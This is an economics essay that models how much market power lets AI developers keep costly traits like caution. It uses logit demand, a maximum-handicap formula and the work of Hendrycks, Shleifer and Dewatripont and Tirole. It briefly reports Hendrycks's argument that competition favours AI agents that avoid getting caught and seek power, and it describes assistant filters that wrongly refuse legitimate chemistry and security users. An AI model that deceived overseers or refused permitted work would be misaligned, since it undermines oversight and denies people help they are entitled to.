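# How far market power lets AI developers choose traits that cost them sales

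## What is being asked, and the economics it rests on

Through training and the limits they attach at release, companies that develop large AI models influence how often a model refuses requests, how readily it expresses uncertainty and how strongly it encourages users to keep talking. In this report, a trait is any stable way of behaving like these. Some traits please customers, but a costly trait lowers demand for the model or raises the cost of supplying it, and a developer that keeps it gives up revenue that a rival may collect.

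A developer has two versions of an assistant ready for release. One declines any request that looks like it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, and because its filters are imperfect, it also turns away some chemistry students and security engineers. The other declines less and gets more use. Can the company release the cautious version and keep selling it for years while its competitors sell something closer to the permissive one?

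Developers have made choices of roughly this kind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They add that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. Because several firms added safeguards in a year of rapid adoption, it is unclear how this affected their sales, or whether any of them would have kept the safeguards if the others had not.

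### The claim that competition decides

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a Darwinian version of the view that developers have no lasting choice about traits that cost them sales. He points out that natural selection needs variation among individuals, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast the variants spread, but doesn't need genes. AI systems meet these conditions, since firms build different models, base new ones on their own or a rival's old ones, and find that customers adopt some more than others. Hendrycks uses "fitness" for how far a system spreads. It is commercial fitness when the system spreads by winning and keeping paid use.

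In one illustration, he compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has all the first agent's options and a few more, so it will generally do better, and firms that want to beat their rivals will adopt it. He argues that a conscientious developer changes little, because "others will build less altruistic agents who will outcompete the altruistic ones".

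Hendrycks's argument extends well beyond sales to deception, power-seeking and the loss of human control, and he counts militaries among the competitors. The commercial part is that where developers compete, a trait that costs sales will disappear, because the developer either drops it or goes out of business. This part does not depend on the rest of his argument.

His conditions for selection indicate which way it will go but not how fast, and his historical evidence does not show how fast either. He describes the move from systems such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, whose explicit rules people could inspect, to deep learning, which is far more versatile but much harder to inspect. Competition did lead the field to give up systems that were easy to inspect, which was a desirable property. But keeping it would have meant an enormous loss of versatility, since Deep Blue could play only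 chess. The episode is therefore weak evidence about a trait that drives away two or three percent of customers. His account of web browsers is closer to the commercial case. Microsoft's monopoly gave Internet Explorer an advantage, since some websites required it and users could not remove it, but it fell behind web technology and lost to Chrome anyway. Market power delayed that loss but did not prevent it, although the browser's slowness was not a trait Microsoft had chosen on principle.

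Hendrycks also describes a world in which a developer does choose its AI's traits. In a short story, a laboratory named OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level AI and sells it at a reasonable price, which discourages others from developing their own. OpenMind comes to dominate AI as Google dominates search, and its researchers' intentions shape most of the advanced AI in existence. Hendrycks calls the story highly improbable, but he does not deny that the developer in it chooses the traits. Someone who replies that firms with market power choose their AI's traits therefore shares his logic and disagrees with him about what the market is like. Most real markets fall between monopoly and unrestrained competition.

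Economists have long given this reply. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, collects several versions of it, including Joseph Schumpeter's remark of 1928 that competing producers must charge the equilibrium price "under penalty of economic death", whereas a monopolist has a motive to do so but is not forced to. In Machlup's own version, a firm under effective competition can pursue only profit, because anything less than the highest profit it can get would fall below the normal rate of return. He admits that this version is flawed because it identifies effective competition by its result. Anyone who wants to know beforehand whether a developer has room to choose needs some other sign of competitive pressure.

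### Markup, rent and the threat of undercutting

Suppose a developer sells a subscription for $20 a month and spends $10 a month, mostly on computing, to serve each additional customer. The $10 difference is its markup. Market power is the ability to charge such a markup without losing every customer to a rival.

Demand elasticity is the percentage fall in sales that follows a 1% price rise. At an elasticity of 2, a developer that raises its subscription price from $20 to $20.20 loses about 2% of its subscribers.

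The Lerner index, after the economist Abba Lerner, expresses the markup as a share of the price:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price

The index here is 10/20, or 0.5. When a firm charges its most profitable price, the index equals one divided by the elasticity, so an elasticity of 2 gives an index of 0.5. An elasticity of 10 gives an index of 0.1, which means a price of about $11.11 at the same $10 cost.

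Markups in ordinary industry may be much smaller than in this example. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, cites estimates that monopoly prices averaged only about 8% above competitive prices. If the competitive price equals marginal cost, the Lerner index is about 0.07.

The extreme case goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand in 1883. Two firms sell identical products that cost them $10 per customer to supply. Each can serve the whole market, and buyers choose whichever is cheaper. A firm that charges $15 loses every customer to a rival that charges $14.99, and the undercutting stops only at $10, where the markup is zero. Two sellers are enough to produce this result, so having few competitors does not prove that a firm has market power.

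In Bertrand's market, the claim that competition decides is exactly right. If one of the two firms added a trait that made its product worth $2 a month less to each customer, it would have to charge $8 to keep them and would lose $2 a month on each. That $2 is the trait's handicap, written φ. A handicap of ten cents would also put the firm out of business, only more slowly. A seller can survive with some handicap if buyers see rival products as different, or if switching suppliers takes time and money. People still disagree about whether AI models are becoming interchangeable to buyers.

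A markup does not guarantee a profit, because an AI developer must pay for research, staff and model training before it serves anyone. Suppose the $20 subscription has 10 million customers, so the markup brings in $100 million a month, and these fixed costs are $90 million, including the ordinary return that investors could earn elsewhere. The remaining $10 million is rent, meaning profit above what it takes to keep the firm in the market. If fixed costs were $100 million, the rent would be zero even though the markup was the same. If competition pushed the price down to $10, as in Bertrand's case, the developer would have nothing left to pay for training.

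The firm therefore faces a break-even constraint, which means that revenue plus any outside funding must cover all its costs, including training. A developer with no rent can keep a costly trait for as long as outside funding covers the shortfall.

### Slack, from Hicks to Leibenstein

A firm earns rent in the market. Slack is what it can spend on aims other than profit and still survive. A firm can have either without the other, since owners may take all the rent as dividends, and a loss-making firm with patient backers may have slack but no rent. Economists have disagreed for decades about where slack comes from and what happens to it.

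In 1935 John Hicks wrote the best-known line on the subject: "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, reprint the passage that leads up to it, in which Hicks observes that profit often changes very little near the most profitable output. In the subscription example, suppose the firm loses one million subscribers for each dollar it adds to the price and gains one million for each dollar it takes off. The best price is then $20, which yields $100 million a month before fixed costs. At $19 the firm still makes $99 million, and at $18 it makes $96 million. A monopolist who finds it tiresome to set the price exactly therefore loses little by setting it roughly. Some traits may work the same way. If customers like an assistant that refuses certain things, there is a most profitable level of refusal, and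 a developer can go slightly past it at small cost. But the loss grows faster than the distance, so Hicks's reasoning doesn't extend to a developer that goes far past that level.

Alchian and Kessel found the quiet life an inadequate explanation. If a monopoly earns less than it could, someone who would run it more profitably has a reason to buy it, so free capital markets should discipline a monopolist even where product markets do not. They allow an exception for monopoly powers that cannot be sold, such as those of the singer Bing Crosby. They argue instead that ease, congenial colleagues and lavish offices are goods like any other, which managers buy more of when the price falls. Managers of a protected monopoly avoid looking too profitable because they fear the state, so they give up little when they spend a dollar of profit on something they enjoy. A cautious trait fits this account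 well enough as one more good, whose price is the profit it costs and which the people in charge will buy less of as that price rises.

Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) treats the firm as a coalition whose members bargain over several goals, which Machlup lists as production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Organizational slack, in the definition Osamu Suzuki quotes from the book, is the gap between the resources an organization has and the payments it must make to hold the coalition together. Slack can arise without anyone deciding to create it. Leibenstein cites Cyert and March for cases in which firms let their unit costs rise while profits were high. Under this definition, if an AI laboratory's safety researchers would resign over a reckless release, caution is one of the payments that hold the coalition together, not a use of slack.

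Oliver Williamson's managers, by contrast, know exactly what they are buying. Williamson, in *Microanalytic Business History*, recalls that his 1964 book, *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior*, assumed managers to be often in effective control and to maximize their own utility, with profit as only one part of it. The other parts, in Machlup's summary, are spending on staff and on the managers' own emoluments. Williamson (1972) gave the name "expense preference" to this taste for particular kinds of spending. The model's limit is a minimum profit. As Koutsoyiannis (1975), in *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion*, explains, shareholders and the financial market require a certain profit in the form of dividends, and managers who fail to deliver it put their jobs at risk. In symbols, managers choose staff S and emoluments M so as to maximize

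U(S, M, π), subject to π ≥ π_min

where π is profit. Put caution in the place of S or M and the result is a simple model of a developer that keeps a costly trait on purpose.

Williamson later played the argument down. He had always thought product-market competition was arguably a weak check in markets dominated by one or a few firms. Alfred Chandler's history of the large American corporation changed his mind by showing that head offices monitored their divisions and moved cash toward the ones that earned most. Such a company works like a small capital market and leaves its division managers less money to spend as they please. This is relevant to any AI laboratory that belongs to a larger company.

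Economists repeatedly estimated that monopoly pricing did very little damage, such as 0.07% of national product in one study of the United States in 1929. Leibenstein contrasted these estimates with evidence of waste inside firms. Productivity missions of the International Labour Organization frequently cut costs by more than 25% through simple reorganization, with no added capital. Labor productivity at one Egyptian oil refinery was nearly double that at another less than half a mile away for many years, until new managers began to improve the weaker one with the same workers. Leibenstein called this kind of shortfall X-inefficiency. He argued that labor contracts cannot specify effort in full, so many people will put in less effort to have an easier working life where competitive pressure is light. He conceded that his cases might be unrepresentative.

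*Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor* (Farrell, 2001) later added a mechanism. A monopoly cannot reward top managers by how they perform against one another (a tournament), so it has a harder time controlling how they behave.

These accounts have different implications for a developer with money to spare. Hicks's monopolist and Leibenstein's workforce use their freedom to take things easy. In Cyert and March, bargaining uses it up. Only Williamson's managers direct it toward things they have chosen, and even they choose staff and perquisites. Some later evidence favors the less flattering accounts. Giroud and Mueller, quoted in *competition and managerial slack* (2009), studied what happened after laws insulated managers from hostile takeovers. Wages, overheads and input costs rose, but only in non-competitive industries, while investment and acquisitions did not change. The managers seem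 to have accepted higher costs to avoid arguments with suppliers and unions. An AI developer sheltered from competition could likewise end up with high salaries, comfortable routines and a model no more cautious than anyone else's.

### Affording, wanting and costing

Whether the cautious assistant survives therefore depends on three things that arguments about competition and AI often run together.

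A developer has to be able to afford a trait that costs it sales. Whether it can depends on markups, rents and outside funding, regardless of whether anyone at the company cares about caution. Machlup thought managers could have any discretion only if no newcomers were likely to enter the market and no existing firm was trying to grow so fast that it had to take business from the others. Even an industry of three or four firms can meet neither condition.

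Someone in control of the developer also has to want a trait that costs sales. Market power removes the pressure to drop such a trait but doesn't give anyone a reason to choose it, and a developer with ample financial slack may spend it on growth, perks or a more engaging product instead. Managers who would give up profit for caution in a comfortable year may also change their minds when a rival is gaining on them, well before they would have to in order to break even.

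Refusals and warnings don't drive every customer away, since a hospital might prefer an assistant that refuses more often than a student would tolerate. Where φ is zero or negative, competition spreads the trait and the developer needs no market power to keep it. Hendrycks grants that there are some economic incentives to make models safer but judges that the desire for performance outweighs them. The relative strength of these incentives may differ a great deal from one trait to the next.

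## How large a handicap a developer can carry

In Bertrand's market of identical products, a seller cannot carry any handicap for long. Finding out how much a developer can carry when customers have different tastes requires a model of demand in which a slightly worse offer loses only some customers. Economists often use the logit. In *The Logit as a Model of Product Differentiation*, Anderson and de Palma (1992) argued that it is flexible, tractable and intuitively sound for markets with a few competing sellers. Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1996) give the book-length treatment of the family of models it belongs to in *Discrete choice theory of product differentiation*.

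### From tastes to profit

Suppose n developers each sell one assistant. Developer i charges a monthly price p_i, spends c on serving each customer, and offers something worth v_i dollars a month to the average person. Individuals depart from the average. Each has a private liking or dislike for each assistant, and the size of these departures depends on μ, the degree of differentiation, which is also in dollars. (The standard deviation is about 1.28μ, so roughly $5 when μ is 4.) Everyone buys from one of the n developers and picks the assistant with the highest personal value minus price. Developer i's share of customers is then

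s_i = exp((v_i − p_i)/μ) / Σ_j exp((v_j − p_j)/μ)

where the sum runs over all n developers. If a developer's assistant becomes worth $1 less at an unchanged price, the ratio of its customers to any rival's falls by 22% when μ is 4 and by 39% when μ is 2.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for companies that sell access to language models, with β in place of 1/μ. As β grows without limit, the market approaches Bertrand competition. The paper studies how much computing a provider spends on each answer, and its model allows users to abstain, which the derivation here does not yet allow.

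Each developer also has fixed costs. Let F be a developer's monthly fixed costs divided by the number of potential customers (everyone in the market, subscribed or not). A developer with fixed costs of $50 million a month in a market of 100 million people has an F of $0.50. A developer's profit per potential customer is (p − c)s − F.

A developer that raises its price by a small amount gains that amount on each customer it keeps, in proportion to s, and loses the markup on those who leave, in proportion to (p − c)·s(1 − s)/μ. At the most profitable price the two balance, so

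p − c = μ/(1 − s)

and the gross profit per potential customer, before fixed costs, is

μ·s/(1 − s).

When all n developers offer equal value, each has a share of 1/n and a gross profit of μ/(n − 1).

### The largest handicap

Now one developer adopts a trait that makes its assistant worth φ less to every customer. It picks a new best price while its rivals leave theirs alone. Let x stand for s/(1 − s), the number of customers it has for each customer of all its rivals together. Its gross profit is μx. From the share formula,

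x = exp((p_rival − p − φ)/μ) / (n − 1)

The rivals' markup is still μn/(n − 1), and the developer's own best markup is μ(1 + x), so the price difference divided by μ is 1/(n − 1) − x. Putting that in and moving the x terms to one side gives

x·e^x = e^(1/(n−1) − φ/μ) / (n − 1)

Ordinary algebra cannot isolate x here, so we use the Lambert W function, which is defined as the inverse function of x·e^x. *Pricing under a multinomial logit model with non linear network effects* (2020) uses the same function to write down the unique price equilibrium of a more general logit market.

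The break-even point needs no special function. The developer just covers its fixed costs when μx = F, so x = F/μ. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives the largest handicap it can carry:

φmax = μ·ln(μ/((n − 1)F)) + μ/(n − 1) − F

The formula is easier to read with G for the gross profit the developer earned before it adopted the trait, which is μ/(n − 1) when developers start equal:

φmax = (G − F) + μ·ln(G/F)

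The first term is the developer's rent per potential customer. If there is no rent, G equals F, both terms are zero, and the developer cannot carry any handicap. If there is some rent, φmax is larger than the rent per potential customer, for two reasons. First, that rent is averaged over everyone in the market, while the developer bears the handicap only on the people it serves. Second, the developer can let some customers go instead of cutting its price enough to keep them all, and those who stay liked its assistant more, on average, than those who leave.

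The same formula covers a trait that raises the cost of supply, such as having a second AI model check every answer. *Concentration-Based Inference for Evaluating Horizontal Mergers* (2024) presents Nocke and Schutz's result that a firm's position in a logit market depends on value and unit cost only through a weighted difference between them. A check that costs $2 a month per customer therefore reduces profit as much as a refusal policy that makes the assistant worth $2 a month less to each customer, and φ can stand for either amount or their sum.

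### An illustration with four developers

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. Four developers start equal, F is $0.50, and one developer adopts a trait with a handicap of $2 a month. The table also varies μ, n and F one at a time.

| μ | n | F | Share before and after | Gross profit before and after | φmax | Survives φ = $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 4 | $0.50 | 25% → 18.4% | $1.33 → $0.90 | $4.76 | Yes |
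| $2 | 4 | $0.50 | 25% → 12.9% | $0.67 → $0.30 | $0.74 | No |
| $4 | 6 | $0.50 | 16.7% → 11.5% | $0.80 → $0.52 | $2.18 | Barely |
| $4 | 4 | $1.00 | 25% → 18.4% | $1.33 → $0.90 | $1.48 | No |

In the first row, the developer cuts its markup from $5.33 to $4.90 and still loses about a quarter of its customers. In a market of 100 million people, its gross profit falls from $133 million a month to $90 million, against fixed costs of $50 million. If it had left its price alone, its share would have fallen to 16.8%, and its gross profit per potential customer would have been less than a cent lower than with the price cut. This illustrates Hicks's point that the profit curve is flat at the top. The largest handicap it could carry would be $3.33 instead of $4.76 if it cut its price by the full handicap to keep every customer.

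Halving μ to 2 cuts φmax by more than four fifths. Developers earn less even without a handicap, so the rent falls from $0.83 to $0.17, and each dollar of handicap drives away more people. A developer could therefore seem comfortable for years as products slowly became more alike, then suddenly be unable to afford a trait it had always had.

Doubling fixed costs reduces the handicap a developer can carry by nearly as much, even though customers are no more willing to leave. A developer whose training costs grow faster than its market also has less room for a handicap, though arguments about commoditization focus on μ and n.

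In the second row, the developer would not exit immediately. The best markup in a logit market is always greater than μ, so a developer that has already trained its model earns something on every customer and has no reason to withdraw it. It fails when it has to pay for its next model, though outside money could delay that.

The version of the formula with G holds for any starting market share, as long as rivals' prices don't change. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. With a μ of 4 and an F of $0.50, a developer with 58% of the market could carry a handicap of about $14.60, and one with 7% could not cover its fixed costs even without a handicap. These figures illustrate the formula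 and are not estimates for OpenAI or Anthropic, because those firms' fixed costs differ and most of their users in the survey paid nothing. But they suggest that a market leader may be able to be very cautious even if the third-placed firm has no room for caution, so the number of developers is a poor guide to how large a handicap any one of them can carry.

Researchers can in principle estimate both μ and φ from people's choices. In a fitted logit, μ is one divided by the size of the price coefficient, and a trait's handicap, φ, is its coefficient divided by the price coefficient. Zou applied this method to choices between hypothetical subscription plans and found that people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. This trait is a data-handling policy, not refusal or caution, and people may overstate what they would pay when the money is hypothetical.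 Still, the result suggests that a single choice by a developer can be worth much more to customers than the $2 in the illustration.

We can also estimate μ from the price elasticity, which in a logit market equals p(1 − s)/μ. If serving a customer costs $10, the four equal developers face an elasticity of about 2.9 when μ is 4 and about 4.8 when μ is 2. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run elasticities just above one, which, taken at face value, would imply more differentiation than in either case. But short-run elasticities miss customers who take months to switch, so they probably overstate μ over the life of a trait.

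### Keeping a trait and spreading it

In the first row of the table, the developer survives with its trait, but only 18.4% of all AI use has the trait, compared with 25% if customers had not minded it. This may satisfy someone who cares about the developer's right to make its own choices, but it may not satisfy someone who cares about how most AI systems behave, because more than four fifths of use goes to assistants without the trait.

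The gap widens if more developers enter. With six developers, the cautious one, which is the only one with the trait, still covers its fixed costs, with about two cents per potential customer to spare. But its trait now reaches only 11.5% of use, a drop of more than a third from its share among four developers, even though nobody has forced the developer to change anything.

If all four developers start with the trait, the shared handicap costs none of them anything, because every customer in this model buys from one of them. Each has 25% of customers and a gross profit of $1.33, as before. If one then drops the trait while the others hold their prices, its share rises to 32% and its gross profit to $1.91, and the trait's share of use falls from 100% to 68%. The other three keep 23% of customers each and earn about $1.20, far above their fixed costs. They can all afford to keep the trait,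 but they may not want to once they see what the defector gained.

A developer's share can fall while its number of users grows. If the market doubled from 100 to 200 million people and total fixed costs stayed the same, the cautious developer would go from 18.4 million customers to 36.8 million, and its finances would improve because F would halve.

This bears on Hendrycks's argument about natural selection, since the costly trait spreads less in the logit market than it otherwise would. But the loss stops at 18.4%, because some people like that developer's assistant enough to accept the trait. Selection would remove the trait entirely only if the loss grew from one generation of models to the next, and nothing in the derivation so far makes it grow.

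### What the model leaves out

The derivation holds rivals' prices fixed, but rivals that gain customers have a reason to charge more. If μ is 4 and all four developers reset their prices, the three rivals each raise theirs by about 15 cents, the handicapped developer keeps 18.8% of customers instead of 18.4%, and φmax rises from $4.76 to $5.11. If μ is 2, φmax rises only from $0.74 to $0.80. Holding them fixed therefore makes the formula slightly understate φmax. The formula would overstate φmax if a rich rival temporarily sold below its own best price to drive a weakened developer out of the market, which this one-period model cannot represent.

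Entry matters more than prices. When μ is 4 and F is $0.50, a ninth equal developer brings gross profit down to exactly $0.50 and φmax to zero. When μ is 2, a fifth developer is enough. *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2019) studies a class of pricing models, including the logit, in which each firm needs to know only one number about the market, a sum over all the offers in it. The paper shows that when firms can enter freely, a change at one firm leaves this sum unchanged in the long run, because entrants make up the difference. If a developer makes its assistant less attractive, other developers fill the gap, so customers as a group end up no worse off and the developer bears the whole cost. How long this adjustment takes depends on how many companies can raise the money to train a competitive model.

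The assumption that everyone buys is also too strong. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports experiments that asked American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50, but the median was only $11.40, so many people would probably go without if assistants became slightly worse or more expensive. The G version of the formula still holds if people can choose not to buy, because going without is just another alternative with a fixed value. But a handicap that all developers share would now lose them sales, because customers can leave the market.

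The gap between that mean and that median also shows how much users differ, but the logit as set up here gives every customer the same φ. This may be its most misleading simplification, because a trait that greatly annoys a few people can reduce profit less than one that mildly annoys everybody, even when the average loss of value is the same. Take the developer that failed at a μ of 2, and suppose that four customers in five don't mind the trait, while the fifth values the product $10 a month less because of it. The average handicap is still $2, but the developer now loses nearly all the customers who mind, keeps its usual quarter of the rest, and makes a gross profit of $0.53, which is enough to survive.

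There is some evidence that tastes vary in this way. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses votes from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, to estimate a mixed logit, in which the weight given to each feature differs across people and prompts. More complex language made answers more appealing in mathematics and coding but less appealing in most requests for practical guidance. The paper is a preliminary draft, and a vote on one answer is not a purchase, but it suggests that φ depends on the use as well as the trait. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, compared with 7% of users overall, and about 43% of users relied on different assistants for different tasks. A customer who resents a cautious assistant in one kind of work may therefore still use it for another.

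The plain logit also spreads lost customers over the rivals in proportion to their size, however similar the products are. *Discrete-Choice Models of Demand*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the problem with commuters, half of whom walk and half of whom take a red bus. If an otherwise identical blue bus joins the route, the logit keeps walkers and red-bus riders equal in number, so each option gets a third. In reality, half would still walk and the two buses would split the rest. Similarly, two entrants that closely copied the existing permissive assistants would take most of their customers from those assistants, and the cautious developer would do better than the 11.5% in the table.

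Lisk (2026) finds a pattern of this kind on OpenRouter, a service that offers many competing models through one interface. Lisk uses a nested logit, which lets customers substitute more readily within a group of products than between groups, and puts open-source models in one group and proprietary models in the other. When one product's price rises by 1%, demand for another in the same group rises by about 0.126% on average, and demand for one in the other group by only 0.008%. The exact ratio deserves little trust, because individual prices hardly moved in the data, which forced Lisk to pool models into broader products, and because OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical. If the pattern holds, a proprietary developer that adopts a costly trait alone loses customers to its closest rivals faster than an average μ would suggest, while a trait that all proprietary developers share might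 cost them few sales, even if open-source models lack it.

In the logit model, customers choose a product each month without regard to what they used before. Real users build up conversation histories, saved preferences and uploaded files, and Zou points out that these make switching harder. A developer that already has many customers would therefore lose them more slowly than the formula implies, though it would have the same trouble winning new ones.

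However, a developer that earns less may train a worse model next time. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), the price that buyers will pay rises with a model's quality, and quality depends on the scale of training, which costs money. A worse model could then reduce revenue further. Having fewer conversations with users might have a similar effect if the developer uses them for training.

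As a rough extension of the example, suppose each dollar of monthly gross profit lost per potential customer lowers the value of the developer's next model, relative to its rivals', by another $2 a month. At a μ of 4, the original $2 handicap grows to about $2.86 with the next model and eventually settles near $3.29. The developer survives, with a share of about 15% and a monthly gross profit of $0.69 per potential customer. If each lost dollar instead lowers the value by more than about $3.31, the handicap eventually passes $4.76 and the developer fails, although it could have carried a constant $2 handicap indefinitely. Nobody seems to have measured this feedback for AI developers. If it is strong, Hendrycks's conclusion could hold even in a market where φmax looks large.

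## Whether competition weakens the will to keep a costly trait

The people in charge of a developer may give up a costly trait well before the handicap reaches φmax, the largest the developer can carry. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated an employer's prejudice as a taste that costs money. An employer that won't hire from some group has to pay more for the workers it does hire, which lowers its profit. As Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) recount in *The Morality of Markets*, Becker argued that perfect competition weeds out such employers. He also argued that a firm with no prejudice of its own will cater to its customers' prejudices, so in his account competition works against owners' tastes but not customers'.

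A developer that keeps its assistant cautious even though it loses sales is giving up profit, as Becker's employers did when they discriminated. The developer's reason is more admirable, but the effect on its finances is similar.

### Caution as something owners buy

Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) applies similar reasoning to conduct that most people approve of. Shleifer assumes that owners value ethical behavior and that it is a normal good, meaning one that people buy more of when their income rises. A firm that cuts its costs by hiring children can lower its prices, which forces its competitors to lower theirs. Some will go out of business unless they hire children too. Even an owner who could survive without child labor now earns less, and so is less willing to pay to avoid it.

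That owner can still afford the ethical choice but no longer wants to make it. The four-developer market of the last section shows how this might happen. Suppose there are 100 million potential customers and a trait has a handicap of 50 cents a month. Lowering the degree of differentiation, μ, from $4 to $2 cuts each developer's rent from $83 million to $17 million a month. A developer that adopts the trait alone loses about $12 million a month in either case, which is about 14% of its rent before the change and about 70% afterwards. The developer survives both times, but many owners who would give up 14% of the rent would refuse to give up 70%.

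Competition spreads only the practices that help a firm compete. Shleifer contrasts two kinds of bribe. An importer that pays a bribe to avoid tariffs lowers its costs, so its competitors have to bribe as well. But when an official demands a bribe for a permit that a firm was entitled to anyway, the bribe raises the firm's costs and gives it a reason to complain.

He expects moral pressure to work best on firms with rents. Protesters can discourage Nike from using child labor because its brand earns it money, and the wealthiest universities can resist commercial activities longest. He expects persuasion to achieve little where competitors have no rents. He is more hopeful about the long run, since competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct. This does not help a subcontractor that refuses to hire children while most shoppers just want cheaper shoes.

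Shleifer's evidence consists of examples, none of which measures whether owners cared less as their incomes fell. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, considers it debatable whether wealthier people are more ethical. It is also hard to say what an AI developer's owners earn, because a founder whose shares are gaining value may feel rich while the company makes a loss.

### The irrelevance result

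Dewatripont and Tirole examine the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will," which people give for selling weapons to dictators or overprescribing opioids. The excuse works best when customers prefer the less ethical product. They may prefer it because the harm falls on others, because they give in to a short-term wish, or because the seller has misled them. The paper does not discuss AI, but an AI system's traits can appeal to customers for any of these reasons. A permissive assistant may help one person break into another's computer, a flattering one may keep a user up later than they would like, and a confident wrong answer may please someone who can't tell it is wrong.

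In the model, each supplier chooses a price p and a level a of the ethical trait, which for an AI developer could be how cautious its assistant is. The trait takes away value worth φ(a) dollars from each customer, so customers respond to the net price

p̂ = p + φ(a)

φ is the handicap from the last section, except that it now depends on a, how much of the trait the developer chooses, and leaves out the cost of supply. That cost goes into c(a), the cost of serving one customer. If customers like the trait, φ falls as a rises.

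Each customer served also has an effect on society, W(a), which improves as a rises, and the owner gives this effect a weight of α compared with profit. An owner with an α of zero cares only about profit. Supplier i chooses its price and its trait to maximize

V_i = [p_i − c(a_i)]·D_i(p̂) + α_i·Σ_j W(a_j)·D_j(p̂)

where D_i is the number of customers it attracts given everyone's net prices. The sum includes rivals' customers, so the owner takes into account that a customer who leaves will probably use something less cautious.

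Suppose making an assistant slightly more cautious would reduce its value to each customer by $1 a month, and the developer's owner thinks the change is worth $1.50 a month per customer. The developer can make the change and cut its monthly price by $1. Customers are then as well off as before, so the developer keeps exactly the same ones, and the owner gives up $1 on each for something they value at $1.50. This is a good trade however many rivals the developer has and however easily its customers would leave. If the owner valued the change at only 80 cents, it would be a bad trade in all of those markets.

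The proof works in the same way. Since p equals p̂ − φ(a), we can write the objective as

V_i = [p̂_i − φ(a_i) − c(a_i)]·D_i(p̂) + α_i·Σ_j W(a_j)·D_j(p̂)

and let the supplier choose its net price and its trait. As long as net prices stay fixed, a change in the trait moves no customers. The derivative of V_i with respect to a_i is then

[−φ′(a_i) − c′(a_i) + α_i·W′(a_i)]·D_i(p̂)

At the best choice this equals zero. D_i is positive, so we can divide by it, which leaves

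αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The left side is what a little more of the trait is worth to the owner per customer, and the right side is what it costs per customer. Demand cancels out, so the intensity of competition, including the number of rivals and how readily customers switch, doesn't affect the owner's choice. Dewatripont and Tirole call this the irrelevance result. The owner's values still matter, since a higher α gives more of the trait.

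A disliked trait drives away more customers when competition is fierce, but each of them was worth less to the developer. If one of the four developers adopts a ten-cent handicap and leaves its price alone when μ is 4, it loses about 1.9% of its customers, each of whom brought in a markup of $5.33. When μ is 2, it loses about 3.8%, but the markup was only $2.67. In both cases, it loses ten cents for every customer it had before. This is why the 50-cent trait cost about $12 million a month at both values of μ.

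Dewatripont and Tirole derive the same result when firms choose quantities instead of prices, when firms tacitly collude, and when customers must search for offers.

Unlike in Shleifer's account, the owner here trades profit for ethics at the same rate whether the firm is rich or poor, because α is a constant. If α fell as the owner's income fell, the equation would still hold, but competition would reduce the trait by reducing α. Shleifer therefore disagrees with Dewatripont and Tirole mainly about whether owners value ethics less when they are poorer, and better models of competition cannot settle that.

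How a firm pays its managers can also change the effective α. In the model, a manager who receives a fraction ξ of the profit behaves like a full owner with a weight of α/ξ, so one who receives a tenth of the profit acts like an owner who cares ten times as much about ethics. If investors responded to tougher competition by tying managers' pay more closely to profit, that alone could reduce caution.

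### Owners with rules, and costs that don't grow with sales

The irrelevance result holds only if owners care about consequences in proportion to the number of customers affected. Dewatripont and Tirole cite some evidence that people think about consequences, though the subjects were not running companies. In an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues, a person could give up €10 to save a mouse. Many more people kept the money when the mouse would survive only if seven others also gave up their €10.

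Some owners keep a rule because they think breaking it is wrong, however many customers it affects. Keeping the rule is worth a fixed amount to them, but its cost grows with sales. Suppose an owner would pay up to $30 million a month to keep a promise that costs $1 a month per customer. The owner will keep it with 25 million customers and drop it with 40 million. If new firms enter and divide the same market into smaller shares, the promise becomes cheaper to keep, so competition makes the owner more likely to keep it. A fast-growing market has the opposite effect. An owner who follows Kant's categorical imperative acts as if every other supplier would copy the choice, and so behaves fully ethically at any level of competition.

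The result also assumes that the cost of the trait is proportional to output. This is true of a second AI model that checks every answer but not of safety research. A research program costing $20 million a month comes to 80 cents for each of 25 million customers, or $2 for each of 10 million. With a general cost function C and q customers, the condition becomes

(∂C/∂a)/q + φ′(a) = αW′(a)

so a smaller firm chooses less of a trait that depends on such research. New entrants could therefore make a developer's rules cheaper to keep and its research harder to justify. If the trait has no effect on costs and only puts off customers, the first term disappears and the irrelevance result holds again.

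The analysis is more complicated when a developer sells several versions of a product, such as a strict assistant and a looser one, to customers who differ in how much they mind caution. In an appendix, Dewatripont and Tirole find that perfect competition gives each group the level of the trait that the irrelevance result predicts for it. A monopolist distorts one version so that the customers it wants to charge more don't switch to the other. Its range is more ethical than the competitive one if customers' alternative to buying is harmless, and less ethical if that alternative is the most harmful one available. For AI, the harmless alternative might be doing without an assistant, and the most harmful might be an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, with its safeguards removed.

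### Fixed prices and free chatbots

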